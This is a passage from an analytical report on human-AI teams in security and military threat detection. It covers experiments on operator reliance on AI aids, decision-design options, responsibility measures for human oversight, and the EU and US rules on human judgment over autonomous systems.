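Zhou and colleagues also built a system that searches robot patrol video for 38 kinds of event, including shootings, smoking and propped-open doors. They chose the events using campus crime records, existing video collections and ratings from police officers. To test the system, they used a ground robot to film ten campus routes by day and night while 22 actors staged 156 events. The system used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose AI model that can analyse video. It drew boxes around people and vehicles in the video and gave the model detailed instructions about the events. For each suspected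 event, the system gave a description, a reason and a confidence level of high, medium or low.

The researchers divided the 20 videos into overlapping 30-second segments and compared the system with Gemini 2.0 alone. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations from the published figures.

| | Gemini 2.0 alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged segments that contained an event | 70% | 47% |
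| Segments with an event that were flagged (hit rate) | 36% | 66% |
| False alarm rate | 7% | 35% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.1 | 0.8 |

HolmesVAD, a model specialized for finding unusual events in video, flagged only about 1% of the segments that contained events. Zhou and colleagues note that models trained on footage from fixed cameras do poorly on video from moving cameras.

The full system found nearly twice as many events as Gemini alone, but it was no better at telling them from ordinary scenes. It mostly lowered the threshold for raising an alert, which Zhou and colleagues intended because they considered a missed incident worse than an unnecessary check.

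A real patrol would produce many false alerts. A new segment began every 25 seconds, so each robot produced 144 an hour. At a false alarm rate of 35%, each robot would raise about 50 false alerts in an uneventful hour, some of them repeats because the segments overlap. The test videos were also unusually eventful, as almost a third of the segments contained an event. If only one segment in a hundred did, about 2% of the full system's alerts would be right, compared with 5% of Gemini's.

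Nine police professionals tried the system on the staged footage. They said it reduced manual work and that its explanations made them more confident, but they worried about false alarms and privacy. Interviews can't show whether the explanations helped them catch the model's mistakes. In the ship task, explanations raised trust without improving decisions.

These figures are a poor guide to how well AI can now detect threats. Gemini 2.0 is several generations old, and comparable figures for current models are hard to find. Most of the events also weren't armed threats. The videos included four scenes of someone holding a weapon, one shooting and no burglaries.

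Some events have no fixed right answer. Officers pointed out that the driver of a parked vehicle might be making a delivery or preparing for a crime, and that a gathering that is normal in a public place may be suspicious on private property.

### One operator with four drones

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) had 41 people supervise four simulated drones that searched for soldiers along possible convoy routes. One screen showed the drones' live camera views, and another showed a map and a list of detections. A new target appeared about every 12 seconds during each five-minute mission, so the time pressure came from the number of targets rather than a time limit on each one.

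The drones photographed targets in all four conditions. In the manual condition, participants labelled each target friendly, neutral or enemy without help from the drone. In the advice condition, the drone suggested a label. In the consent condition, it filled in the label and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drone filed the label itself, and the participant could correct it afterwards. The drones missed two targets in each mission and, except in the manual condition, mislabelled two more.

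| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 61 | 54 | 53 |
| Participants who chose the wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Advice alone hardly helped, although the drones giving it correctly labelled 92% of the targets they found. In the consent condition, participants received the same information but identified more targets and reported less stress and workload. The main difference was that they no longer had to select every label themselves. When targets arrive this quickly, the time and effort needed to act on a recommendation may matter as much as its accuracy.

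Participants also left more errors uncorrected when autonomy was higher. They failed to correct the largest share of wrong labels in the veto condition, where they also found fewer of the targets the drones had missed. The differences in route choice are too small to mean much.

The drones alone would have correctly identified 22 of 26 targets, or 85%, by the study's counts. Participants in the consent and veto conditions therefore each identified about one more target than the drones would have alone. This differs from the usual laboratory result, perhaps because participants could search for targets the drones had missed as well as check the drones' labels. The study may understate how much people differ in using such systems, because Rebensky and colleagues excluded six participants with extreme levels of trust or distrust.

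Software can also advise operators on how to manage the drones. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators followed most of this advice and thought they could manage 7.5 drones with it and 6.8 without it. These figures measure the operators' confidence and don't show how many drones they could supervise without missing something.

### Sixteen search missions

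Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, studied real robots searching for objects such as backpacks, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. They analysed four earlier runs in caves, then carried out 12 controlled 30-minute missions on an outdoor course. Two expert operators worked with three or four ground robots. In half the missions they could redirect or steer the robots, and in the other half the robots explored by themselves. The operators checked the robots' detections in both conditions, because the detectors raised many false alarms in unfamiliar surroundings.

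Teams with an operator in control found 90 of 96 objects, compared with 81 when the robots explored alone. The total of 81 appears to include two objects found just after time ran out. Most of the difference came from one pair of missions, in which the operator's team found 14 objects and the autonomous robots found 7. The autonomous robots had trouble getting past a narrow gap, and the operator got his team through. In the other five pairs, the totals were 76 and 74. The operators helped mainly by dealing with an occasional serious failure, which an average over routine scenes would hardly reveal.

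The operators also had less time to check detections when they controlled the robots. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at each detection and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds when the robots explored alone. They also reported a higher workload when in control. Familiarity may explain some of the difference in speed, because each operator did the autonomous mission second, on a course he had just searched. A delay of three minutes matters little when the target is a backpack, but it would be far too long for an armed intruder.

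After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators took over because they lacked confidence in the robots, and the robots then rolled over and damaged their hardware. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) notes that the results may not apply to less experienced operators, because both men had taken part in about 100 runs.

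### When two robots show different things

An operator with several robots may receive conflicting evidence about the same place. In their master's thesis *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chalmers University of Technology, Sweden, 2026), Andersson and Othman studied this with 33 people and simulated video. A ground robot drove along a route while a drone flew about ten seconds ahead. The robot stopped at possible obstacles, and the participant had to choose whether to let it continue or take manual control.

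In the trials that Andersson and Othman analysed, the robot's live view always showed a clear path. The drone's earlier picture also showed a clear path in half of the trials, but in the other half it showed a truck or fallen logs in the way. Participants took control in 31.8% of the trials where the two views conflicted and 7.6% of those where they agreed. So the outdated picture changed some decisions, but most people relied on the live view.

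Decisions took 3.6 seconds on average and were not significantly slower when the views conflicted. Decision times varied so much, however, that the study could easily have missed a moderate delay. Participants spent about 22% of their viewing time on the drone's picture whether or not the views conflicted. Only three said they would rather not have the picture, although it conflicted with the robot's view half the time. Many valued the chance to prepare for what lay ahead.

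The conflict in the experiment was easier to resolve than one in threat detection would be. If a drone saw logs on a road that now looks clear, the logs are probably gone. But if it saw a man with a gun and the ground robot sees him empty-handed ten seconds later, the gun may be under his coat. The operator has to combine the two views, and the experiment did not test whether people can do that.

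### Trained screeners and novices

Chavaillaz and colleagues compared 30 certified airport screeners with 30 students who had no screening experience. Participants looked for guns and knives in grey X-ray images of bags, with up to 20 seconds per image and an on-screen countdown. Half of each group had an aid, which they could set to mark the suspicious item, give a general warning about the bag or stay off. The aid was right 75% of the time. It never missed a weapon, but it sometimes marked harmless bags or the wrong item.

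| | Screeners, no aid | Screeners, with aid | Novices, no aid | Novices, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Agreed with "target" | – | 76% | – | 58% |
| Agreed with "no target" | – | 96% | – | 88% |

On average, screeners had a d′ of 2.31 and novices 1.32. Only the novices improved significantly with the aid. The evidence that they improved more than the screeners did is weaker (p = 0.06), and each column of the table represents only 15 people.

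The screeners could have gained much more from the aid. Those without it found about 76% of weapons and raised false alarms on about 6% of harmless bags, as calculated from their d′ and c. If half the aid's failures were false alarms and half were marks on the wrong item, it correctly cleared three quarters of the harmless bags. A screener who accepted every "no target" would then have cut her false alarm rate to about 1.5% and raised her d′ to about 2.9, provided her errors were independent of the aid's. However, the participants did not know that the aid never missed a weapon, and it would be dangerous to assume that of a real aid.

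Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners agreed with the aid more often than novices because experience helped them judge how reliable it was. A simpler explanation is that screeners were better at the task. Without the aid, screeners found about 76% of weapons and novices found about 48%, so screeners would have agreed with more of the correct alerts even if both groups had ignored the aid.

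Rieger and colleagues conclude from their luggage experiment that moderately reliable aids add little for people who already do the task well. The radiologists described earlier did not improve on average even with an AI that was more accurate than most of them. It is also unclear whether training in AI explains why West Point cadets resisted wrong advice from an AI better than the public did.

These studies of trained people used still images, so they may not have tested skills that matter with video. Officers told Zhou and colleagues that they use shoes and trousers to follow people across recordings, because suspects often change their jackets. If experience teaches operators to notice things that an aid overlooks, they will share fewer of its errors and could add more to the team than students do.

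## Which designs lead to better decisions?

The best-supported designs either combine answers that people and the aid gave separately or send the operator only the scenes where she can help most, so she doesn't have to weigh the aid's advice. Changing how a display presents a recommendation has had less consistent effects, and some of these changes take more time than the warehouse operator has. No known experiment has compared the designs on threat video, so the evidence comes from other tasks, such as judging skin lesions, labelling radar contacts and solving logic puzzles.

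### A second person breaks the tie

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person judges the case, also without advice, and that answer is final.

Suppose each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all three make independent errors. Then

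accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah.

In the first term, the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, only the first person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with them. In the third, only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with it.

The warehouse operator is right in 84.1% of scenes (h = 0.841) and the better aid in 93.3% (a = 0.933). If a colleague of the operator's ability settles their disagreements, the three terms are 0.785, 0.047 and 0.125. The team would then be right in 95.7% of scenes, compared with 93.3% for the aid alone, and the colleague would have to look at about 20% of scenes. In the dot task, people of about the operator's ability who received advice from an equally good aid were right about 90% of the time.

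Shared errors can reverse this result. The tree's accuracy falls to about 90%, below the aid's own, with the correlations Steyvers and colleagues estimated (0.7 between two people and 0.4 between a person and a program). The colleague tends to make the same mistake as the operator, and together they outvote an aid that was right. If the aid were only as good as the two people, the tree would still raise accuracy from 84% to about 88%.

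Berger and colleagues tested the rule on ten existing datasets with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The cases included skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes and news headlines. They simulated the rule by pairing people who had judged the same case without advice, then compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points when they pooled the data. It also found more positive cases in every dataset.

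The difference came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| Share of final answers that were right | AI right, person wrong (21% of cases) | AI wrong, person right (13% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person receives the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% |

People who received advice usually kept their first answer. The tie-breaker had no first answer to defend, so they sided with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This helped overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

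On average, the tree was clearly more accurate than people with advice, but only about as accurate as the AI alone. In 1,000 cases, using the tree or always siding with the AI would settle about 210 disagreements correctly, compared with 175 for people with advice. The tree also required more staff, because a second person had to judge between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues did not test two people who both had advice.

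Four of the datasets also included people who saw the AI's explanations, in 16 different versions. The tree did better than 11 of these versions, about as well as two and worse than three. The three that did better than the tree all came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right only 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70% in that task, because a tie-breaker who is guessing will reject half of the AI's correct answers that reach them.

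The tie-breaker's skill makes a large difference. When the first person was one of the weaker performers, the tree was 17 points more accurate than advice with a strong tie-breaker, but one point less accurate with a weak one. A security team could therefore reserve its most experienced operator for disagreements.

The datasets don't show how long a second opinion takes. In the warehouse, both people would have to judge the man within the same five seconds, which means paying two operators to watch the same feed. Alternatively, the door could lock whenever the operator and the aid disagree, and unlock if the colleague answers "clear". If the operator and the better aid make errors independently, this would hold up about one harmless visitor in five.

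### Sending the operator only some of the scenes

In the confirmation tree, a person still judges every case, which an operator with several robots may not have time to do. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) studies a system in which the aid examines a batch of objects, decides the easier ones itself and refers the rest to the operator, who decides those without seeing the aid's assessment. The method accounts for the operator becoming less accurate as she receives more objects.

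The method gives each object a referral index:

index = expected cost if the aid decides − expected cost if the operator decides.

If p is the aid's estimate of the probability that an object is hostile, the aid's expected cost is the lower of p × (cost of a miss) and (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). The operator's expected cost depends on p and on her hit and false alarm rates at a given workload. For each possible workload w, the system selects the w objects with the highest indexes and adds up those indexes. It then chooses the workload with the largest total. Kaza and colleagues proved that this minimises the expected cost if the probabilities and error rates are accurate and the operator's errors are independent of the aid's.

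The experiment used a simulated radar display modelled on a combat control simulator. Participants clicked on moving dots to read details such as speed, altitude and weapons, then followed a decision tree to label each one "hostile" or "non-hostile". Each round lasted two minutes, and each object took 9 to 15 seconds. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would have a hit rate of 87% and a false alarm rate of 4.6%. The automation used a simpler tree, with a hit rate of 81% and a false alarm rate of 18%. Participants lost 12 points for a miss and 8 for a false alarm.

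The table shows the index for three objects, calculated from these figures. For 15 objects, the calculation assumes that the operator finishes ten in two minutes and the computer labels the other five at random. A simple model with the same assumptions roughly matched the participants' results.

| Aid's estimate that the object is hostile | Expected cost if the aid decides | Index, operator has few objects | Index, operator has 15 objects |
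|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 0.4 | −1.1 | −2.6 |

The operator should receive a doubtful object even when she is busy, and a probably harmless one only when she has time. She should not receive an object that the aid rates as 95% likely to be a threat. She is more accurate than the aid overall, but she doesn't know the aid's rating and would miss 13% of such threats.

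In a first group of participants, accuracy fell as the number of objects rose from 6 to 15. In the main experiment, with 14 participants, Kaza and colleagues compared their method with a policy that referred seven randomly chosen objects from each batch of 30. Their method referred a similar number, rarely more than nine, and led to lower costs. The difference was far too large to be due to chance (t = 25.6). In simulations, the method cut costs by at least 15%, and a version that chose objects by index but always referred the same number did almost as well. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right objects rather than adjusting the workload.

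Random referral is an easy policy to beat, so a better test would compare the index with a simple rule, such as referring the objects for which the aid's confidence is lowest. Kaza and colleagues also excluded people who finished less than 55% of their tasks, including 10 of the 28 in the first experiment. Some of them may have been the operators who struggle most with a heavy workload.

Referring only the aid's uncertain cases to an operator saves time across a queue of scenes, but it doesn't help the operator decide faster about any one scene. It also leaves the aid's confident mistakes unchecked. For example, if fog causes the aid to classify an armed man as harmless with 99% confidence, no operator will review the scene.

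### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also learn when a person's help is worth the interruption. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a system to do this on 134 simulated missions. It learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an operator's help would add. The operator helped with navigation, not with identifying threats.

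Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions. They placed waypoints to guide it when it got stuck and checked its labels for detected objects. In one session the robot never asked for help. In another it followed a fixed rule and asked for help when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
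|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests for help | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Seconds until the robot recovered | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored more and interrupted people less with the learned requests. The difference in recovery time was not statistically significant, and people trusted the robot about equally in all three sessions. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how accurately participants checked the objects, so it is unclear whether fewer interruptions improved their accuracy.

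Learning when to ask about threats would be harder. A robot can immediately measure how much ground it covered after a person helped, but it may never find out whether a man it labelled "clear" was armed. A recovery time of 11 seconds is also too long for the warehouse, where a patrol robot would have to ask while the man was still crossing the yard.

### Answering before the advice

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing, make people think before they can accept a recommendation. For example, the operator might have to answer before seeing the advice, or click a button to see it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that such designs reduced overreliance on an AI more than explaining its recommendations did. But the better people performed with a design, the less they tended to like and trust it. The designs helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

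*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, by Swaroop and colleagues, measured how long the extra thinking takes. In its second experiment, 316 online participants solved logic puzzles by choosing medicines for sick aliens. They earned full credit for the best medicine and half credit for one that worked less well. The AI's recommendations would have scored 70%. Some participants saw timers with a suggested but unenforced limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

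| | Score, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Matched poor advice, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 86 | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 77% | 76 | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 79 | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, it made little difference when the advice appeared. With timers, people who had to answer before seeing the advice gave final answers that matched the poor advice less often, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and their scores were not significantly higher. The last column includes people who would have chosen the same medicine without advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids this problem by counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

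Whether operators should see the advice immediately or answer first depends on the kind of time pressure. At these speeds, someone who saw the advice with the puzzle would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points, while someone who had to answer first would finish about 22 puzzles and earn about 17 points. An operator with a long queue of scenes would therefore do better to see the advice immediately. Answering first makes more sense when operators have enough time for each decision and following a wrong recommendation would be disastrous.

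Fourteen seconds is almost three times as long as the warehouse operator has. The delay would probably be shorter for a simple visual judgement, but the benefit might be smaller too. The participants could check the AI's recommendation against written rules, whereas someone watching a dark video often has nothing to check it against. Answering first also guards against accepting bad advice, which is a less common mistake than rejecting good advice if the aid is much better than the operator.

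### Showing context or evidence

The display could instead help the operator recognise when the aid is likely to fail. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked people to decide, with no time limit, whether a probe should land on Mars. Some participants first saw the positions of satellites, the weather and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Everyone then studied charts of the planned path, gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

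Two experiments had 90 participants each. In the first, the AI was always right. Context improved people's first answers, but the groups ended up about equally accurate because those without context switched to the AI's answer. In the second, the AI was right 60% of the time, and people with context were less likely to agree with it when it was wrong, though they still accepted roughly 40% of its wrong recommendations. Those who saw the context also reported more effort and mental demand.

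The AI in the second experiment failed only in certain weather, and the context screens showed the weather. The result therefore supports showing operators the conditions in which their aid tends to fail, but it is weaker evidence for the value of background information in general. In the warehouse, the screen could warn that the aid is unreliable in fog or when headlights shine into the camera. The operator could read this before anyone appeared, so it would take no time from the decision. In the ship task described earlier, by contrast, people saw reasons along with the recommendation, and these did not significantly improve their decisions.

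A more radical design leaves out the recommendation and shows only the evidence for and against a threat. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested designs with and without recommendations on 290 online participants, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. Some participants received only its recommendation, some also received additional information, some explored the evidence without a recommendation, and a control group had no AI.

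Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received only a recommendation needed less evidence before they reported a theme, with a criterion (c) 0.19 lower than in the control group. Adding an explanation increased the difference to 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as the control group, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their criterion was no different.

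The lower criterion, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", could also have been an improvement, because the baseline criterion in their analysis was a very cautious 1.16. If the warehouse operator, with a d′ of 2, started from that criterion and lowered it by 0.19, she would catch 51% of threats instead of 44%, and her false alarm rate would rise from 1.5% to 2.4%. With 100 threats in 10,000 scenes, she would catch 7 or 8 more threats and raise about 90 more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed threat is compared with a false alarm.

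The shift may also have occurred simply because people this cautious rarely report a theme, so following an AI that reported themes more often would lower their average criterion. The experiment still gives designers a good reason to check hits and false alarms separately, because a new display can change which errors a team makes without changing its overall accuracy.

### Fitting the help to the person

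Some people follow wrong advice much more readily than others. Swaroop and colleagues found that, among the half of their timed participants who followed poor advice most, having to answer before seeing the advice raised scores on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. The other half scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice immediately.

*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) tested a quick way to identify the two groups. The researchers gave participants easy puzzles with deliberately wrong advice. Two of these puzzles were enough to assign 92% of participants to the right group.

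In a second experiment, with 526 people and timers on the screen, the system adapted its help after the two test puzzles. For people who followed wrong advice readily, it showed recommendations only when the AI was certain. For the others, it showed every recommendation with the puzzle, except on easy puzzles where the AI was certain, when they had to answer before seeing it. The table compares this with showing everyone every recommendation with the puzzle, and with giving each group the help designed for the other. Scores are in percentage points above or below the AI's own.

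| | Ready followers: score | Ready followers: seconds | Others: score | Others: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help designed for their group | +3 | 32.5 | +5 | 50.6 |
| Help designed for the other group | −3 | 37.5 | +8 | 39.8 |
| Advice always shown with the puzzle | −3 | 31.0 | +9 | 43.5 |

The adapted help made ready followers more accurate, but it didn't significantly improve the average score of all participants. The table suggests that hiding uncertain recommendations from everyone might have worked at least as well as personalising the help. Hiding them worked for the ready followers. The others were about 11 seconds faster this way than with the help designed for them, and their scores were no worse.

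But that rule had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong. Once the system had adapted to people who readily followed its recommendations, it never showed them a wrong one. A real detector is sometimes confident and wrong, and hiding its uncertain recommendations would also hide some correct ones. Still, using the aid's confidence to decide what to show may work better than showing it as a number, because people in the dot task made little use of the confidence ratings.

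More elaborate systems learn from experience which kind of help to give. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes one that adjusts its help to a person's skill, how much they like analytical thinking and the AI's confidence. It shows a full recommendation, gives a partial explanation or withholds the answer. In two experiments, 316 and 964 people chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. Those using the version trained to maximise accuracy did better than those who always received a recommendation and an explanation.

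A security team could test its operators during training, so that adapting the aid to each operator took no time from urgent decisions. The tests should use recorded or staged scenes, because a deliberately wrong label on live video could let a real attacker through. The team would also need to repeat the tests, because people in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments used the AI differently depending on the kind of help they saw early on.

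### Choosing a design

The table lists the conditions in which each design seems most suitable. These judgements are based on the experiments above, and a team would need to test them on its own video.

| Design | Aid's accuracy compared with the operator's | Time available | Worse kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation shown with the scene | Clearly higher | A few seconds, or a long queue | Misses, if operators are otherwise too cautious |
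| Second person breaks ties | Similar, with both people well above chance | Enough for a second look, or two operators watching at once | Misses, if the door stays locked until the tie is broken |
| Referral by workload | Higher on some scenes and lower on others | A queue, with several seconds for each referred scene | Either, because the formula includes both costs |
| Robot asks for help | Lower in situations the robot can recognise | Ten seconds or more | Either, if the robot waits safely for an answer |
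| First answer before advice | Similar or lower | Enough for two decisions | Whichever error the aid makes more often |
| Context about the aid's weaknesses | Higher, except in known conditions | Time to read it before the scene appears | Whichever error the aid makes in those conditions |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Similar or lower | Tens of seconds | False alarms |
| Uncertain recommendations hidden | Higher when the aid is confident | A few seconds | Either, if the aid's confidence is reliable for both answers |

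## Does a human's final decision make the team safe?

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the operator's final say improves on the aid alone only if she is right in more than half of the scenes where she overrules it. An operator with full authority can fall short of this, or can meet it but overrule the aid so rarely that she hardly ever changes the outcome. Most rules on human oversight require that a person be able to decide, but set no standard for how good the decisions must be.

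### How much of the decision is hers?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of the operator's share in what the team does. It depends on how well someone who knew only the aid's recommendation could predict the action that followed:

share = H(action | recommendation) / H(action)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If there are two possible actions and one has probability p, then

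H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 when both actions are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The top of the fraction is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once the recommendation is known. The operator's share is therefore 0 if the recommendation always determines the action and 1 if the two are independent.

The warehouse operator has a d′ of 2, and her aid has a d′ of 3 and is right 93% of the time. If half the scenes contain threats, her errors are independent of the aid's, and she shifts her criterion by the ideal amount, she answers "threat" half the time, so H(action) is 1 bit. She overrules the aid in 3.5% of scenes, which leaves 0.22 bits of uncertainty about her answer once the aid's recommendation is known. Her share is therefore 22%, although she formally decides every case. In fog, where her d′ falls to 1, she should overrule the aid in only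 about 2 scenes in 1,000, and her share falls to 2%.

Douer and Meyer analyzed a weapon that finds and classifies targets but leaves the decision to engage to an operator. The operator's share of responsibility fell below 20% when the classification aid's sensitivity (d′) was more than twice hers, and was close to zero when it was more than three times hers. When the two were equally sensitive, her share was 40–60% if both were good and 60–80% if both were poor, because a poor aid gives her little reason to change her mind.

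The operator's share rises if she and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of error is. With an aid three times as sensitive as the operator, her share rose from under 10% to 40–50% when her β differed from the aid's by a factor of more than ten. An operator who thinks killing a civilian is far worse than the designers assumed would have good reason to reject many of the aid's recommendations.

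The model gives the same result whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless she stops it, because it does not account for time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge. Suppose the warehouse system acts on the recommendation whenever the operator is too slow, and she is too slow in a random half of the scenes. Her share then drops from 22% to 13%. It would probably drop further in practice, since people in the aircraft task took longer to reject wrong advice than to answer without advice.

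### A larger share can mean more errors

These figures describe an ideal operator. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) also calculated a measured share from people's actual decisions. This share can be misleading because the formula counts every departure from the recommendation, including mistaken ones, as the operator's contribution. The table applies the formula to the warehouse, with error counts per 1,000 scenes.

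| Operator | Her share | Aid's errors she corrects | New errors she adds | Team's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal shift | 22% | 25 | 10 | 51 |
| Half the ideal shift | 43% | 42 | 45 | 70 |
| Ideal shift, in fog | 2% | 1 | 1 | 67 |
| Flips a coin and ignores the aid | 100% | 33 | 467 | 500 |

The operator who makes half the ideal shift, as people in the dot task did on average, has twice the ideal operator's share and catches more of the aid's errors. But she also overrides so many correct recommendations that the team makes slightly more errors than the 67 the aid makes alone. A rule that required a minimum share would favor her over the ideal operator. I would therefore treat a share near zero as a warning that the operator's approval is not much of a safeguard, but I would not take a high share as evidence of safety.

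The measure also faces a moral and legal objection. Douer and Meyer distinguish role responsibility, the duties for which an operator must answer, from causal responsibility, her actual effect on outcomes, and they measure only the second. An operator who approves every alert without looking at the video has a share of zero, but her failure to look is a reason to blame her. The share is an average over all scenes, while an inquiry would ask whether, in one scene, she could have seen that the object was an umbrella and had time to do so. The formula also doesn't divide the machine's share between the supplier who set the threshold and the commander who chose to use the system.

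Douer and Meyer worry about the opposite injustice, that the law will blame an operator for harm she could hardly have prevented. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system fails. Both concerns seem right to me. A low share of responsibility doesn't excuse an operator who never looked, but it counts against an organization that cites her approval as proof of safety.

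### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of the systems the Act classes as high-risk. Suppliers must enable the people who oversee such a system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations and to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that extended the deadlines came into force on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so these duties would not apply to a drone used only by the military.

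A supplier could do much of what Article 14 requires before a shift begins, by teaching operators how often the aid errs and in what conditions. But knowing this may not change a decision made in five seconds. In the simulated drone strikes, the robot told the students that it could make mistakes, and they still usually switched to its answer. Article 14's passage on automation bias also covers only over-reliance, so training that made operators suspicious of every alert could satisfy it and still make them less accurate with a good aid.

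The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers only armed systems, so it doesn't apply to an unarmed patrol robot.

The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it points out possible targets but an operator selects which ones to engage. Most of the experiments described so far use this arrangement. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, when the officials must verify that the interface and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review because a human makes the final selection. But the ResQu model suggests that the operator's selection may add almost nothing if the aid is much better than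 the operator.

Semi-autonomous weapons must still go through realistic testing, and the armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no standard for how many wrong cues an operator should catch. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't make clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who determines it.

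Supporters of the policy see that flexibility as useful, but they don't all describe it the same way. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* takes the standard to mean that commanders and operators must remain able to understand, intervene in and override a system. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, emphasizes the human judgment that authorizes force before a weapon is deployed. On the second reading, a commander could satisfy the directive hours before the operator's five-second decision, and that decision would hardly matter for compliance.

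If safety depends on the operator's own judgment, the evidence is mixed. People in the aircraft task resisted most wrong advice and took about two and a half seconds on average, so some independent judgment is possible within seconds when the evidence is still on the screen. Participants in the simulated drone strikes, who could no longer check the evidence, followed wrong advice much more often. Neither experiment tested trained weapons operators, so neither can establish that the operator in a military team exercises independent judgment.

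The directive may also have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, so the update was due in early September. Anyone applying the directive should check for a version later than January 2023. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that, in the same month as the order, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the duty to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The draft would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, but neither phrase specifies what a test engineer should measure.

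Governments have not agreed on anything more precise internationally. In September 2026, ministers at a forum in New York called for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons to begin in November (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) said it regretted that the November conference failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Days later, its president argued for human control of warfare at the UN Security Council (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026). A treaty requiring human control would not settle whether an operator with five seconds and a dark video can exercise it.

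### Testing the team before it starts work

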